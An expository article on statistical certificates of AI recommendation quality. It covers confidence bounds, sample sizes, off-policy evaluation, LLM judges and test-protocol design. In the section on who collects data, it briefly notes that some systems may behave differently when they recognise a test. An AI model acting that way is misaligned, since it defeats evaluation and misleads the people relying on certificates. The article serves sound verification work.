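# Statistical certificates of recommendation quality from sampled outcomes

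## What a statistical certificate claims

A statistical certificate of recommendation quality is a guarantee about how well a decision-making system performs on average, computed from a sample of outcomes. It serves people who must decide whether to rely on a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, such as telecom operators. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators expect learned controllers to tilt antennas and set transmission power in coming 6G networks. To protect its intellectual property, a vendor may deliver such a controller as a sealed program or a remote interface, so the operator can only send in a situation and see which action comes back. People who take advice from an AI system on matters beyond their own expertise are in much the same position, but they can still follow the advice a number of times and record what happened.

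Suppose an adviser recommends a treatment for each patient, and each treatment either succeeds or fails. A verifier, the person or body that must decide whether to rely on the adviser, draws 1,000 cases, follows the advice in every one and counts 800 successes.

The adviser's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that turns a situation into a recommended action. The *outcome score* is the number the verifier gives to what happened afterwards. Here it is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, but in other cases it can be any number between 0 and 1. The policy's *value* is its expected outcome score over the situations it will meet, which in this example is its long-run share of successes. The verifier can't observe the value, only a sample average, here 0.8, which may be higher than the value by chance. A policy with a value of 0.78 would reach 800 successes or more in about 7 of every 100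 such tests.

The verifier therefore reports a number lower than 0.8. A *lower confidence bound* is a number computed from the sample that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ, the *error rate*, which the verifier chooses beforehand. With δ = 0.05, one standard method gives a bound of 0.761 for 800 successes in 1,000 cases, and sharper methods give a slightly higher one. The *certificate* consists of this bound, its error rate, the population of cases it refers to and the assumptions it needs. For example, it might read, "Over patients like those referred to this clinic, the adviser succeeds in at least 76.1% of cases. The procedure used to compute this figure gives one that is too high at most 5% of the time, provided that the sampling met the conditions listed."

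Whether 0.761 is good enough depends on the deployment threshold, which expresses how much failure the buyer will tolerate. GS and colleagues distinguish this threshold from the confidence level, which controls the uncertainty that comes from a finite sample. A clinic that needs a success rate of 0.75 can accept the adviser, but one that needs 0.78 cannot accept it on this bound, even though the sample average is above 0.78.

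### What 95% confidence means

Write V for the policy's value and L for the lower confidence bound. The guarantee is

Pr(L ≤ V) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the bound L is random here. Another thousand cases would have produced a different L, but the true value V would have been the same. The 95% confidence therefore describes the procedure. If verifiers repeated it many times, drawing new cases each time, L would exceed V in at most 5% of the repetitions.

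The confidence level applies to the procedure that computes the bound, not to the particular adviser being certified. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation on certifying new policies from old data, gives the example of an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance. The researcher computes 0.8, and can say only that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound. The researcher cannot say that the performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because the policy's value is fixed and, once the data are in, so is the bound.

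Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the term "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the mistake of reading a procedure's confidence level as the probability that a particular reported interval is correct. They show why it matters with a deliberately silly procedure, and the same idea applies to lower bounds. Suppose a verifier ignores the outcomes, rolls a twenty-sided die, and reports a lower bound of 1 if the die shows a 20 and 0 otherwise. For any adviser that sometimes fails, the reported bound is wrong exactly 5% of the time, so this is a valid 95% procedure. Yet anyone who sees the bound knows that a 1 is false and a 0 is true, so 95% is not a sensible degree of belief in either case.

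The difference matters in practice when good advisers are rare. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 advisers, each on its own fresh sample, and approves every one whose bound reaches 0.75. Of these advisers, 990 have values below 0.75 and the other 10 are excellent. The procedure may approve about 50 of the poor advisers without exceeding its 5% error rate. If it also approves the 10 excellent ones, five out of six approved advisers will be poor. To work out the probability that a particular approved adviser is good, the verifier must also judge how common good advisers are. The statistician Bowley raised this objection when Jerzy Neyman first presented the theory in 1934. As Morey and colleagues recount, Bowley pointed out that we know only that either the value lies within the limits or an improbable event has occurred.

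Neyman answered that the theory offered a rule for acting and had never offered a degree of belief. The user decides to "behave as if we actually knew" that the bound is true, and accepts being wrong at a known rate. A verifier who has to say yes or no to an adviser could reasonably want such a rule. But most readers take the word "confidence" to mean something else, and training seems to help little. In a letter published in Gelman's *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals* (2014), the psychologist Rink Hoekstra reported that researchers understood confidence intervals almost as poorly as students who had never taken a course in statistical inference. Textbooks may be partly to blame. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers found in *Improving the Interpretation of Confidence and Credible Intervals* that introductory textbooks differ strikingly in how they explain the idea.

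### Why the verifier need not understand the policy

Each test case starts with a randomly drawn situation. The policy recommends an action, someone carries it out, and the verifier records a score between 0 and 1. To the verifier, this score is a random number with average V, and each independently drawn case gives another score from the same distribution. The policy's inner workings can affect the certificate only through that distribution, and the theorems behind certificates hold for every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. When the score records only success or failure, a single unknown number, the chance of success, determines the whole distribution.

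The number of cases needed depends on the range of the score, the margin the verifier will accept between the sample average and the bound, and the error rate. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard method needs ln(1/δ) / (2 × margin²) cases, where δ is the error rate. A margin of 0.039 at δ = 0.05 takes about 1,000 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many, while cutting the error rate to 0.1% at the original margin raises the number only to about 2,300. The number does not depend on how many parameters the model has, the length of its reasoning, or the gap between its expertise and the verifier's.

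Finding a good policy takes far more trial runs than testing one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys the number needed to learn a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. With S situations, A actions and H decisions in a row, the best known rate is about S × A × H³ / ε² runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 10 decisions, that comes to 10,000,000 / ε². Testing one given policy in the same setting, with each decision scored between 0 and 1, takes about 150 / ε² runs at δ = 0.05, however many situations there are. Thomas gives a more extreme example of a learning algorithm with a guarantee of near-optimality that would need roughly 10^17 time steps on a toy problem similar to a four-by-four grid.

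The verifier can use a smaller sample because the policy is fixed before the sample is drawn, so the policy cannot depend on chance features of that sample. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, found the same effect in a different problem. A learner asks k questions of a data set, choosing each based on earlier answers, and the amount of data needed to keep the answers trustworthy grows roughly with the square root of k. If the learner then publishes the answers, a user can reconstruct all the questions and check them together on fresh data, with a sample that grows only with the logarithm of k. For a million questions, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14.

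### Proofs that convince without insight

A formal proof can convince people of a theorem they could not have proved themselves, because a reader or a computer can check it line by line without understanding why the theorem is true. An *interactive proof* lets a verifier check a claim by putting random questions to a more powerful party, the prover. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives an example that uses arithmetic on remainders after division by a large number x. Some remainders are squares in this arithmetic and others are not (for x = 7 the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4), and nobody knows a fast way to tell them apart when x is large. The prover claims that a certain remainder y is not a square.

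To test the claim that y is not a square, the verifier squares a random number and tosses a coin. On heads, the verifier sends the square; on tails, the square multiplied by y. The prover must say which it was. If y is not a square, the two kinds of message differ, and a prover able to recognise squares always answers correctly. If y is a square, both kinds look exactly alike, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A false claim therefore survives 20 rounds with probability 2^−20, less than one in a million. Passing every round convinces the verifier that y is not a square, but the verifier still does not know how to determine this alone.

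A statistical certificate resembles an interactive proof in that the verifier relies on random checks instead of understanding and chooses the acceptable chance of error. But an interactive proof settles one particular statement, whatever strategy the prover follows, and Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. A statistical certificate concerns an average over a population, and the verifier has to trust a good deal about how the cases entered the sample.

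*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) discusses a case in which a guarantee can cover either a single schedule or the model's schedules in general. An organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule from a language model is free of conflicts. The schedule has J requirements, and if it contains a conflict, checking one requirement at random exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. With enough of these checks, the organizer can bound the chance of accepting this particular schedule if it is faulty. A certificate that 95% of the model's schedules work would not give the same assurance, because any particular schedule could be among the other 5%.

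The stronger guarantee is clearly preferable when it is available. It requires a claim structured so that local checks detect falsehood at a known rate, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to each application to establish that rate. "This treatment will help this patient" is not structured that way. Often the only available check is to carry out the recommendation and see what happens, so a verifier relies on averages instead.

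### The assumptions behind the number

Deriving a bound of 0.761 from 800 successes requires that the policy stayed fixed, the test cases were independent and representative of those in actual use, the scoring was honest, and the worst possible score was known. The count of successes usually doesn't show when one of these assumptions fails, so the verifier has to run the test in a way that ensures they hold.

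A random policy still counts as fixed as long as the same rule handles every case. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the verifier has tested two policies on 500 cases each. The rule must also predate the sample. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) states explicitly that data collection starts after training has ended and that nobody modifies the model during the evaluation. An adviser trained on the 1,000 test cases could memorize all the right answers and still be useless on new cases.

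It is harder to guarantee that the sampled cases represent future ones. Thomas mentions a robot whose joints have worn since engineers collected the data, and bacteria that have become resistant to a treatment that worked in the records. If a fifth of actual patients belong to a group absent from the sample, and the adviser fails all of them, its value may be as low as 0.8 × 0.761, or about 0.61.

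Cases are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from ten days, 100 a day, and all the cases from one day succeed or fail together. The verifier then effectively has ten observations, eight of them good, and the lower bound from the same method falls from 0.761 to 0.41. GS and colleagues guard against this in simulation by starting every run from a new random state with newly drawn noise. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a policy that must handle many different tasks, where repeated runs of one task provide little information about the others. Its method bounds performance within each sampled task, then separately accounts for the limited number of tasks sampled.

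The verifier can use imperfect scores if it can bound how much the errors change the average. Couteau and colleagues show that if two scorers may disagree completely on a share ρ of cases and by at most γ on the rest, their averages differ by at most ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. If the clinic's records are wrong about at most 2% of outcomes in the whole population, the verifier can subtract 0.02 and certify 0.741. The verifier can't make this correction when the adviser's owner does the scoring and nobody knows how often the scores are wrong.

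As for the worst score, suppose one recommendation in 10,000 causes a disaster that the verifier would score at −1,000. That alone lowers the value by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.7. A sample of 1,000 cases will contain no such disaster about 90% of the time, and a verifier who had assumed that scores never fall below 0 would then certify a value near 0.76. Not knowing the best possible score is less harmful, because Thomas uses methods that give valid lower bounds even when scores have no upper limit.

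The methods described so far use *direct testing*, in which the verifier follows the adviser's recommendations to see how they turn out. Sometimes that is too dangerous. Thomas considers a disease that is sometimes fatal, for which doctors already have a way of choosing treatments and an algorithm now proposes another. The hospital's records show what the doctors did and how each patient fared. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of the old policy (the *logging policy*) to estimate the value of the new one (the *target policy*). It gives more weight to cases in which the new policy would have been more likely than the doctors to choose the recorded treatment. No patient has to receive an untested recommendation, but the verifier has to know how the doctors made their choices, and the records must include enough patients who received the treatments that the new policy favours.

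## Choosing the outcome and the claim

The same 1,000 outcomes can support several claims about an adviser, so a clinic has to decide what it wants to know before it collects them. The simplest claim is that the policy's value is above a threshold. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes algorithms for digital marketing that offer this guarantee and let the user set both the threshold and the error rate.

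A clinic that already treats patients may care more about whether the adviser would improve on its current policy. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, study algorithms that return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy at least as good as the current one, and they treat the current policy's value as known. A clinic that has to estimate this value from another 1,000 cases can split the error rate equally between the two estimates, which widens each margin from 0.039 to 0.043. If the adviser has 800 successes, the clinic can claim an improvement only if the doctors have 714 or fewer. Even then the adviser may be mediocre, because the doctors may be doing badly. Comparing the adviser with the best available policy is harder, because nobody has that policy to test.

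A regulator might instead require a failure rate below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a hypothesis test that presumes the failure rate is at or above the limit, and they certify the system only if the data contradict that presumption. Some good systems will therefore go uncertified because there is too little data. The algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) follow the same principle and can return "No Solution Found" when there is too little data to establish safety.

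### Two advisers with the same average

When every outcome is a success or a failure, the failure rate is 1 minus the value, so the two claims are equivalent. With graded scores, two advisers can have the same value but different failure rates. Suppose the score is the share of lost function that a patient regains. Half of adviser A's patients score 0.7 and the other half score 0.9. Of adviser B's patients, 95% score 0.84 and the other 5% score 0.04. Both advisers have a value of 0.8. The clinic calls any score below 0.5 a failure, so A's failure rate is 0 and B's is 5%.

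The table gives the true figure for each claim, followed by the 95% bound from 1,000 cases in which these shares come out exactly.

| Claim | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.80 (at least 0.761) | 0.80 (at least 0.761) |
| Failure rate | 0% (at most 3.9%) | 5% (at most 8.9%) |
| 10th percentile of scores | 0.70 (at least 0.70) | 0.84 (at least 0.84) |
| Average of the worst tenth | 0.70 (at least 0.43) | 0.44 (at least 0.10) |

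Adviser B has the better 10th percentile, because B's bad cases make up only 5% of the total and all fall below that percentile. A does better on the average of the worst tenth, which includes those cases.

On average, at least 100 of 1,000 sampled scores fall at or below the true 10th percentile, and the chance that fewer than 85 do is below 5%. The 85th lowest score is therefore a lower bound on that percentile with at least 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of scores.

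To bound the average score of the worst tenth of cases, the clinic can fix a reference score in advance, say 0.7, and record how far each case falls short of it, counting 0 for cases that reach it. The average score of the worst tenth is at least 0.7 minus ten times the average shortfall over all cases. The factor of ten also multiplies the sampling margin, so these bounds are much weaker than the others. For the worst hundredth, the factor would be a hundred.

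Each bound in the table has its own 5% error rate. A clinic that wants all four to hold at the same time with 95% confidence can compute each with a 1.25% error rate.

### Why the worst score must be known

The bounds on the value and on the worst tenth rely on scores never falling below 0. Without a lower limit, no number of cases is enough to establish such bounds. The statisticians Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no useful confidence interval for a mean works for every distribution. In the modern form given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), any interval that works for every distribution has infinite expected length when scores have no limits.

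This is because a sample can easily miss a rare disaster, as in the earlier example, so two policies with very different values can produce the same data. Suppose one policy has a value of 0.8, and a second behaves identically except that one case in 100,000 ends in a disaster scored at −80,000, which lowers its value to about 0. A sample of 1,000 cases from the second policy has a 99% chance of containing no disaster, in which case it looks just like a sample from the first. A procedure that gives the second policy a correct lower bound 95% of the time must report 0 or less for about 95% of these disaster-free samples. It must then do the same for the first policy, whose value is 0.8. Making the imagined disaster rarer and worse pushes the bound down without limit.

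Unlimited gains don't prevent a valid lower bound on the mean. Suppose an adviser picks investments whose payoffs are never negative but have no upper limit. The verifier can fix a cap of 2 in advance and count every larger payoff as 2. Capping can't raise the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. If the capped payoffs average 0.8 over 1,000 cases, the standard method gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 2 × 0.039, or about 0.72. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops sharper tests that assume only that scores are non-negative and work even when the variance is infinite.

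Losses need some other restriction. *Can we have it all?* (2025) limits the moments of the distribution (averages of powers of the scores) instead of its range, but a verifier can't confirm such a limit from the sample, for the same reason that the sample can't rule out the disaster. A verifier could also switch to a quantile. The argument about the 85th-lowest score doesn't assume a floor, and *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) recommends the median because it is robust to extreme values. But a claim that is robust to extreme values doesn't protect against them, because it can hold even when they are disastrous.

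Often the simplest approach is to give the score a floor, for example by assigning 0 to death and to anything worse. The bound is then valid, but a single death and an outbreak that kills hundreds get the same score. A clinic that worries about rare disasters needs a separate claim about how often they occur.

### Proxies, delays and scores the policy can influence

A clinic may want its patients to be well in a year but must decide about the adviser this month. It can score a proxy, such as recovery at 30 days, but the certificate then covers only that proxy. To extend the certificate to a year, the clinic needs a limit on relapses. If at most 4% of all patients recover by day 30 and relapse within the year, the clinic can subtract 0.04 from 0.761 and certify 0.721. But a relapse rate taken from the doctors' past patients may be too low for patients treated on the adviser's recommendations.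 If the developer selected the adviser for its 30-day results, the adviser may favour treatments that bring quick, short-lived relief.

Late outcomes can also bias the success rate. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 results have arrived and 740 are successes. Leaving out the missing cases gives a success rate of 0.82, but the patients who got worse may be the ones who didn't come back. If the clinic counts all 100 missing cases as failures, the success rate is 0.74 and the lower bound is 0.701, which holds whatever happened to those patients.

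An adviser can also affect the score without affecting the patient's health. If patients rate their own recovery, an adviser that explains its choices persuasively may get higher ratings for the same results. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. The clinic can reduce it by scoring an outcome that doesn't depend on the patient's opinion, such as a blood test result, or by using assessors who don't know whose advice a patient followed.

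### AI judges and prediction-powered inference

Evaluators often use a language model as the judge when experts can't grade thousands of diagnoses or plans. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the truth in 90% of cases can still overstate a policy's value by as much as 0.1. An adviser with a true value of 0.7 could then score 0.8. With 100,000 judged cases, the standard method would give a lower bound of 0.796, which is well above the true value.

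In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) describes a panel of six language models that scored 860 real student essays on four topics. The panel's agreement with human raters was "substantial" by the usual convention. A standard test on the panel's raw scores found a significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The discrepancy arose mainly because the panel scored one topic too generously.

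*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge with a small number of human scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the judge's average over many cases and subtract its average error, which they estimate from cases that people have scored as well:

estimate = average judge score − average of (judge score − human score).

Suppose a judge scores 20,000 of the adviser's cases and passes 85% of them. Experts and the judge then both score another 1,000 cases, drawn at random from the same population. The experts find 800 successes, but the judge passes 850 cases because it passes 70 of the failures and fails 20 of the successes. The judge therefore overstates the success rate by 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 80%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

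The corrected estimate is more precise when the judge's errors vary less. Its variance is the variance of the judge's scores divided by 20,000, plus the variance of the differences between human and judge scores divided by 1,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an exact expression for yes-or-no scores, which here comes to 0.000094, compared with 0.00016 for the 1,000 human scores alone. The corrected estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 1,700 human scores alone. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's scores to minimise the variance. With a weight of about 0.75 here, it raises the equivalent number of human scores to nearly 1,900.

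Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human scores needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit is a problem for a verifier whose adviser is more expert than any available judge, which is where reducing the need for human scores would help most.

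With few human scores, the refinement can do worse than using those scores alone, because it also estimates the judge's quality from them. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate that for normally distributed scores, the correlation between judge and human must exceed 1/√(n − 2) before PPI++ beats n human scores alone. For n = 30 that is 0.19. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores and a squared correlation of at least 0.4, at which the gain is roughly one half. The evaluator must also choose the cases for human scoring at random and adjust the judge's prompt only on other cases. In the essay example, Arawjo repeated the corrected analysis with 300 random choices of essays for human scoring and found a difference between topics 5% of the time, about the rate the analysis's error level allows.

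Most of these results rest on a normal approximation, a weaker guarantee than the one behind 0.761. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version that holds at any sample size. It bounds the judge's average and its average error separately and divides the error rate between them. In the clinic example, if 0.01 goes to the judge's average and 0.04 to its error, the standard method yields a bound of 0.709, worse than the 0.761 the clinic would get from its 1,000 human scores alone. The margin doubles because the difference between two scores can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Methods that account for how little the differences actually vary lower the bound less.

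Feng and colleagues instead measure how often the judge flags true failures and how often it flags successes. In the example, these rates are 65% and 2.5%. If a policy failed in exactly 25% of cases, the judge would therefore flag about 18.1% of cases. After an allowance for sampling error, the test certifies a failure rate below 25% if the judge flags fewer than 16.5%. It flags 15%, so the adviser passes. Feng and colleagues accept a less sensitive test than prediction-powered inference because theirs also shows how the judge errs, which here includes missing about a third of failures. They present the test as valid at any sample size, but the allowance relies on a normal approximation and estimated rates, so a cautious verifier should treat the test's error rate as approximate.

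All these corrections assume the human scores are correct. If the experts can't tell good advice from bad, the correction reproduces their mistakes. Observed outcomes are a better standard when the verifier can get them, and the method works just as well with other scores that are easy to collect. For example, the clinic could follow every patient for 30 days and a random 1,000 of them for a full year, then use the one-year outcomes to correct the estimate based on the 30-day outcomes.

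### Who collects the data

A vendor who runs the test can produce a misleading certificate without falsifying any outcomes. If it runs 20 separate tests at δ = 0.05 and publishes the most favourable, the chance that at least one bound is false can reach 64%. It can also exclude unfavourable cases. Suppose 1,050 patients took part, 800 recovered, and the vendor excludes 50 of those who didn't. The published bound is then 0.761, while the bound from the full sample is only 0.724.

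False records are another danger. In direct testing, a verifier who knows the maximum number of false records can subtract their largest possible effect from the bound, as with scoring errors. Tests that reuse another policy's records are much more fragile, because a few records may carry most of the weight. Ozisik and Thomas found that very few corrupted records could lead several such tests to approve a policy worse than the current one. Limiting the weight of any single record restores a guarantee if the user knows the maximum number of bad records, but the test then approves fewer good policies.

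The best protection is for the verifier to draw the cases and record the outcomes, or to appoint someone with no stake in the result. The vendor should hand over a fixed policy before anyone selects the cases, and should not learn which ones they are, since some systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. The protocol should state in advance:

- the population, the score and its lowest possible value;
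- the claim, its threshold and the error rate;
- the number of cases and the treatment of missing outcomes;
- how many tests will take place, with a commitment to publish them all.

When an AI model does the scoring, Arawjo's reporting checklist also includes the model's exact version and prompt, how the evaluator chose cases for human scoring, and the measured agreement between the model's scores and people's.

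### A threshold set by an authority

Someone still has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that the European Union's AI Act and comparable frameworks require evidence that a system's risk is acceptable but set no numerical limit. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. A statistical test would then give an upper bound on the system's failure rate. (They call the acceptable probability δ, a symbol that elsewhere in this subject usually means the error rate of the test.) They base this approach on aviation, where the guidelines allow a critical function such as flight control at most one failure in a billion hours. Separating the two steps prevents a developer from quietly picking a threshold its system happens to meet, and lets anyone who repeats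 the test challenge the result.

The proposed test is weaker than the principle. Its basic component, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these numbers follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and uses the normal curve to estimate the probability of an error. This estimate is not distribution-free, because it assumes normality. A sample can show that the middle of a distribution looks normal, but a failure rate of one in a billion depends on the extreme tail, where the sample has no data.

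Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact counts on networks of about 300 neurons. That is accurate enough for ordinary failure rates, but not for rates as low as one in a billion. When the inputs were sentences with typing errors, the sampled values often failed the normality check, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee does not hold in such cases. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of exact counts in two comparisons.

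A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality, the standard method behind the 0.761 bound, to allow for the limited number of inputs. This step does not assume a normal distribution, but it starts from RoMA's estimates, so any errors in those estimates carry over. It also uses only inputs that the network initially classifies correctly, so it measures only how stable correct answers are. As a proof of concept, Levy and Perl describe certifying an automatic braking system to the aviation standard. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10^18 images to achieve a margin of one in a billion.

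## Testing the policy directly and counting samples

The bound of 0.761 for 800 successes in 1,000 cases comes from Hoeffding's inequality (1963). It is a *concentration inequality*, a theorem that limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average. It assumes only that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so verifiers often use it to decide how many cases to test. Other methods give tighter bounds from the same cases, but every method requires some minimum number of cases to reach a given precision.

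### Hoeffding's inequality

The verifier computes a lower bound on the policy's value V by subtracting a margin ε from the sample average. The bound is false when the average exceeds V by more than ε, and the proof limits the probability of this. Let S be the sum, over all n cases, of the score minus V. The average exceeds V by at least ε when S is at least nε.

The proof works with e^(λS) instead of S, where λ is any positive number. This turns the sum into a product, and when cases are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. Each case contributes a factor of at most e^(λ²/8), which is what a normal distribution with variance 1/4 would contribute, and 1/4 is the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have. The expected value of e^(λS) is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8).

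Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative reaches c times its expected value with probability at most 1/c. When S is at least nε, e^(λS) is at least e^(λnε), so this happens with probability at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). The limit holds for every λ and is smallest at λ = 4ε, which gives

Pr(sample average ≥ V + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the error rate δ and solving for n gives the sample count:

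n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a margin of 0.05 requires about 600 cases and a margin of 0.01 about 15,000. Cutting δ to one in a million multiplies either count by only 4.6, because the count depends on the logarithm of δ. If scores span a range of R instead of 1, the count is multiplied by R².

This count fixes the distance between the sample average and the bound, but the average may fall below the true value. Suppose an adviser with a true value of 0.80 needs a bound of at least 0.75 to pass. With 600 cases the margin is 0.05, so the adviser fails whenever its sample average is below 0.80, which happens about half the time. The verifier needs about 1,400 cases to give the adviser a 95% chance of passing.

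### Sharper bounds from the same cases

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, which is the variance of an adviser that succeeds half the time. Most advisers' scores vary less. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that uses the sample variance s² instead. Its margin is

√(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

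The first term is small when scores vary little. The second allows for error in estimating the variance and shrinks quickly as n grows. With 800 successes in 1,000 cases, the two terms are 0.034 and 0.009, so the bound is 0.757, slightly worse than Hoeffding's. With 990 successes, the first term falls to 0.009 and the bound is 0.973, compared with 0.951 for Hoeffding's.

When each case either succeeds or fails, the verifier can calculate the probability of any number of successes exactly. The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, uses these probabilities to set a lower bound on the policy's value. For 800 successes, the bound is 0.778, the value at which the probability of 800 or more successes is exactly δ. The true value falls below the bound only when the count is among the highest outcomes, which together have a probability of at most δ. Statistical software can compute the bound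 as the δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters 800 and 201.

| Method | 800 successes | 990 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.761 | 0.951 |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | 0.768 | 0.980 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.757 | 0.973 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.778 | 0.983 |

The sharper form also comes from Hoeffding's 1963 paper, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2022). It replaces the factor e^(λ²/8) with the exact factor for success-or-failure outcomes, and it remains valid for graded scores.

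Clopper-Pearson is the best choice in the table for success-or-failure scores, but it doesn't apply to graded scores. For those, empirical Bernstein is best if the scores vary little. Half of adviser A's patients in the earlier example score 0.7 and the other half 0.9, so the average is again 0.8. Empirical Bernstein gives a bound of 0.783, compared with 0.768 from the sharper Hoeffding form. With 1,000 cases at δ = 0.05, empirical Bernstein gives a higher bound than ordinary Hoeffding when the standard deviation of the scores is below about 0.35. At a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what an 80% success rate produces, it needs about 3,900 cases to do so. The verifier has to choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the highest of several bounds afterwards raises the error rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed bounds based on betting, which were tighter than both Hoeffding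 and empirical Bernstein in their experiments.

Part of the inefficiency of Hoeffding's bound comes from the exponential step in its proof, and that part remains even when the variance is known. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2020) compares exponential bounds with the tail of the normal distribution, which sample averages follow closely when n is large. If an average has a 5% chance of exceeding the true value by some margin, the exponential bound shows only that the chance is at most 26%. Bringing the bound down to 5% for the same margin takes about 2.2 times as many cases. At an error rate of one in a million, it takes only about 1.2 times as many.

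In Kuchibhotla and Zheng's simulation, each method was allowed to be wrong up to 5% of the time. Hoeffding's was wrong 0.2% of the time and Bernstein's 0.6%. A refinement by the mathematician Vidmantas Bentkus, which replaces the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, was wrong 1.4% of the time. All three were therefore more conservative than they needed to be.

### The fewest cases any test can use

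A sharper bound reduces the number of cases needed, but that number still grows as the inverse square of the margin when the margin is small. To see why, suppose the verifier wants to certify that a policy's value is above a threshold t. The test should approve an adviser with value t at most 5% of the time and one with value 0.8 at least 95% of the time. The number of cases this requires depends on how differently the two advisers behave.

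*Relative entropy* measures the difference. For two success rates a and b it is

kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This is the average evidence that one case provides for a over b when a is the true rate, measured as the logarithm of how much more likely a makes the outcome. Independent cases add up, so n cases provide n × kl(0.8, t). The verdict depends only on the cases, so it can't contain more evidence than they do. A verdict of "approve" that occurs 95% of the time for one adviser and 5% for the other contains kl(0.95, 0.05), or 2.65. Any such test therefore needs

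n ≥ 2.65 / kl(0.8, t).

The limit also covers tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, if n is the average number of cases they use. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann and Cappé, 2014) uses an inequality of this type to find how many samples it takes to identify the best of several options.

The table compares the limit with the number of cases that two of the methods need to approve the 0.8 adviser 95% of the time.

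| Threshold | Lower limit | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 380 | 750 | 1,400 |
| 0.78 | 2,200 | 4,500 | 8,900 |
| 0.79 | 8,700 | 17,600 | 35,400 |

Moving the threshold from 0.78 to 0.79 halves the distance to the adviser's value and roughly quadruples every number in the row. For a small distance ε, relative entropy is close to ε² / (2t(1 − t)), so the required number of cases grows with 1/ε² for any test. Because of the factor t(1 − t), the same distance takes fewer cases to establish when failures are rare. Distinguishing a 99% success rate from 97% takes at least about 290 cases, compared with 2,200 for distinguishing 80% from 78%.

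Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, proved a similar limit on the width of two-sided confidence intervals for any scores between 0 and 1. For a success rate of 0.8 and 1,000 cases, their formula gives a minimum width of 0.030 for a valid 95% interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.050 wide, so a better statistical method could narrow it by at most about 0.020. A verifier who needs a much smaller margin has to test more cases or choose a score that varies less.

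### Normal approximations and the bootstrap

Evaluators of language models seldom use guaranteed bounds. When they report error bars at all, they usually rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. A 95% lower bound is the sample average minus 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error is the sample standard deviation divided by √n. This gives 0.779 for 800 successes and 0.985 for 990, both slightly higher than the Clopper-Pearson bounds.

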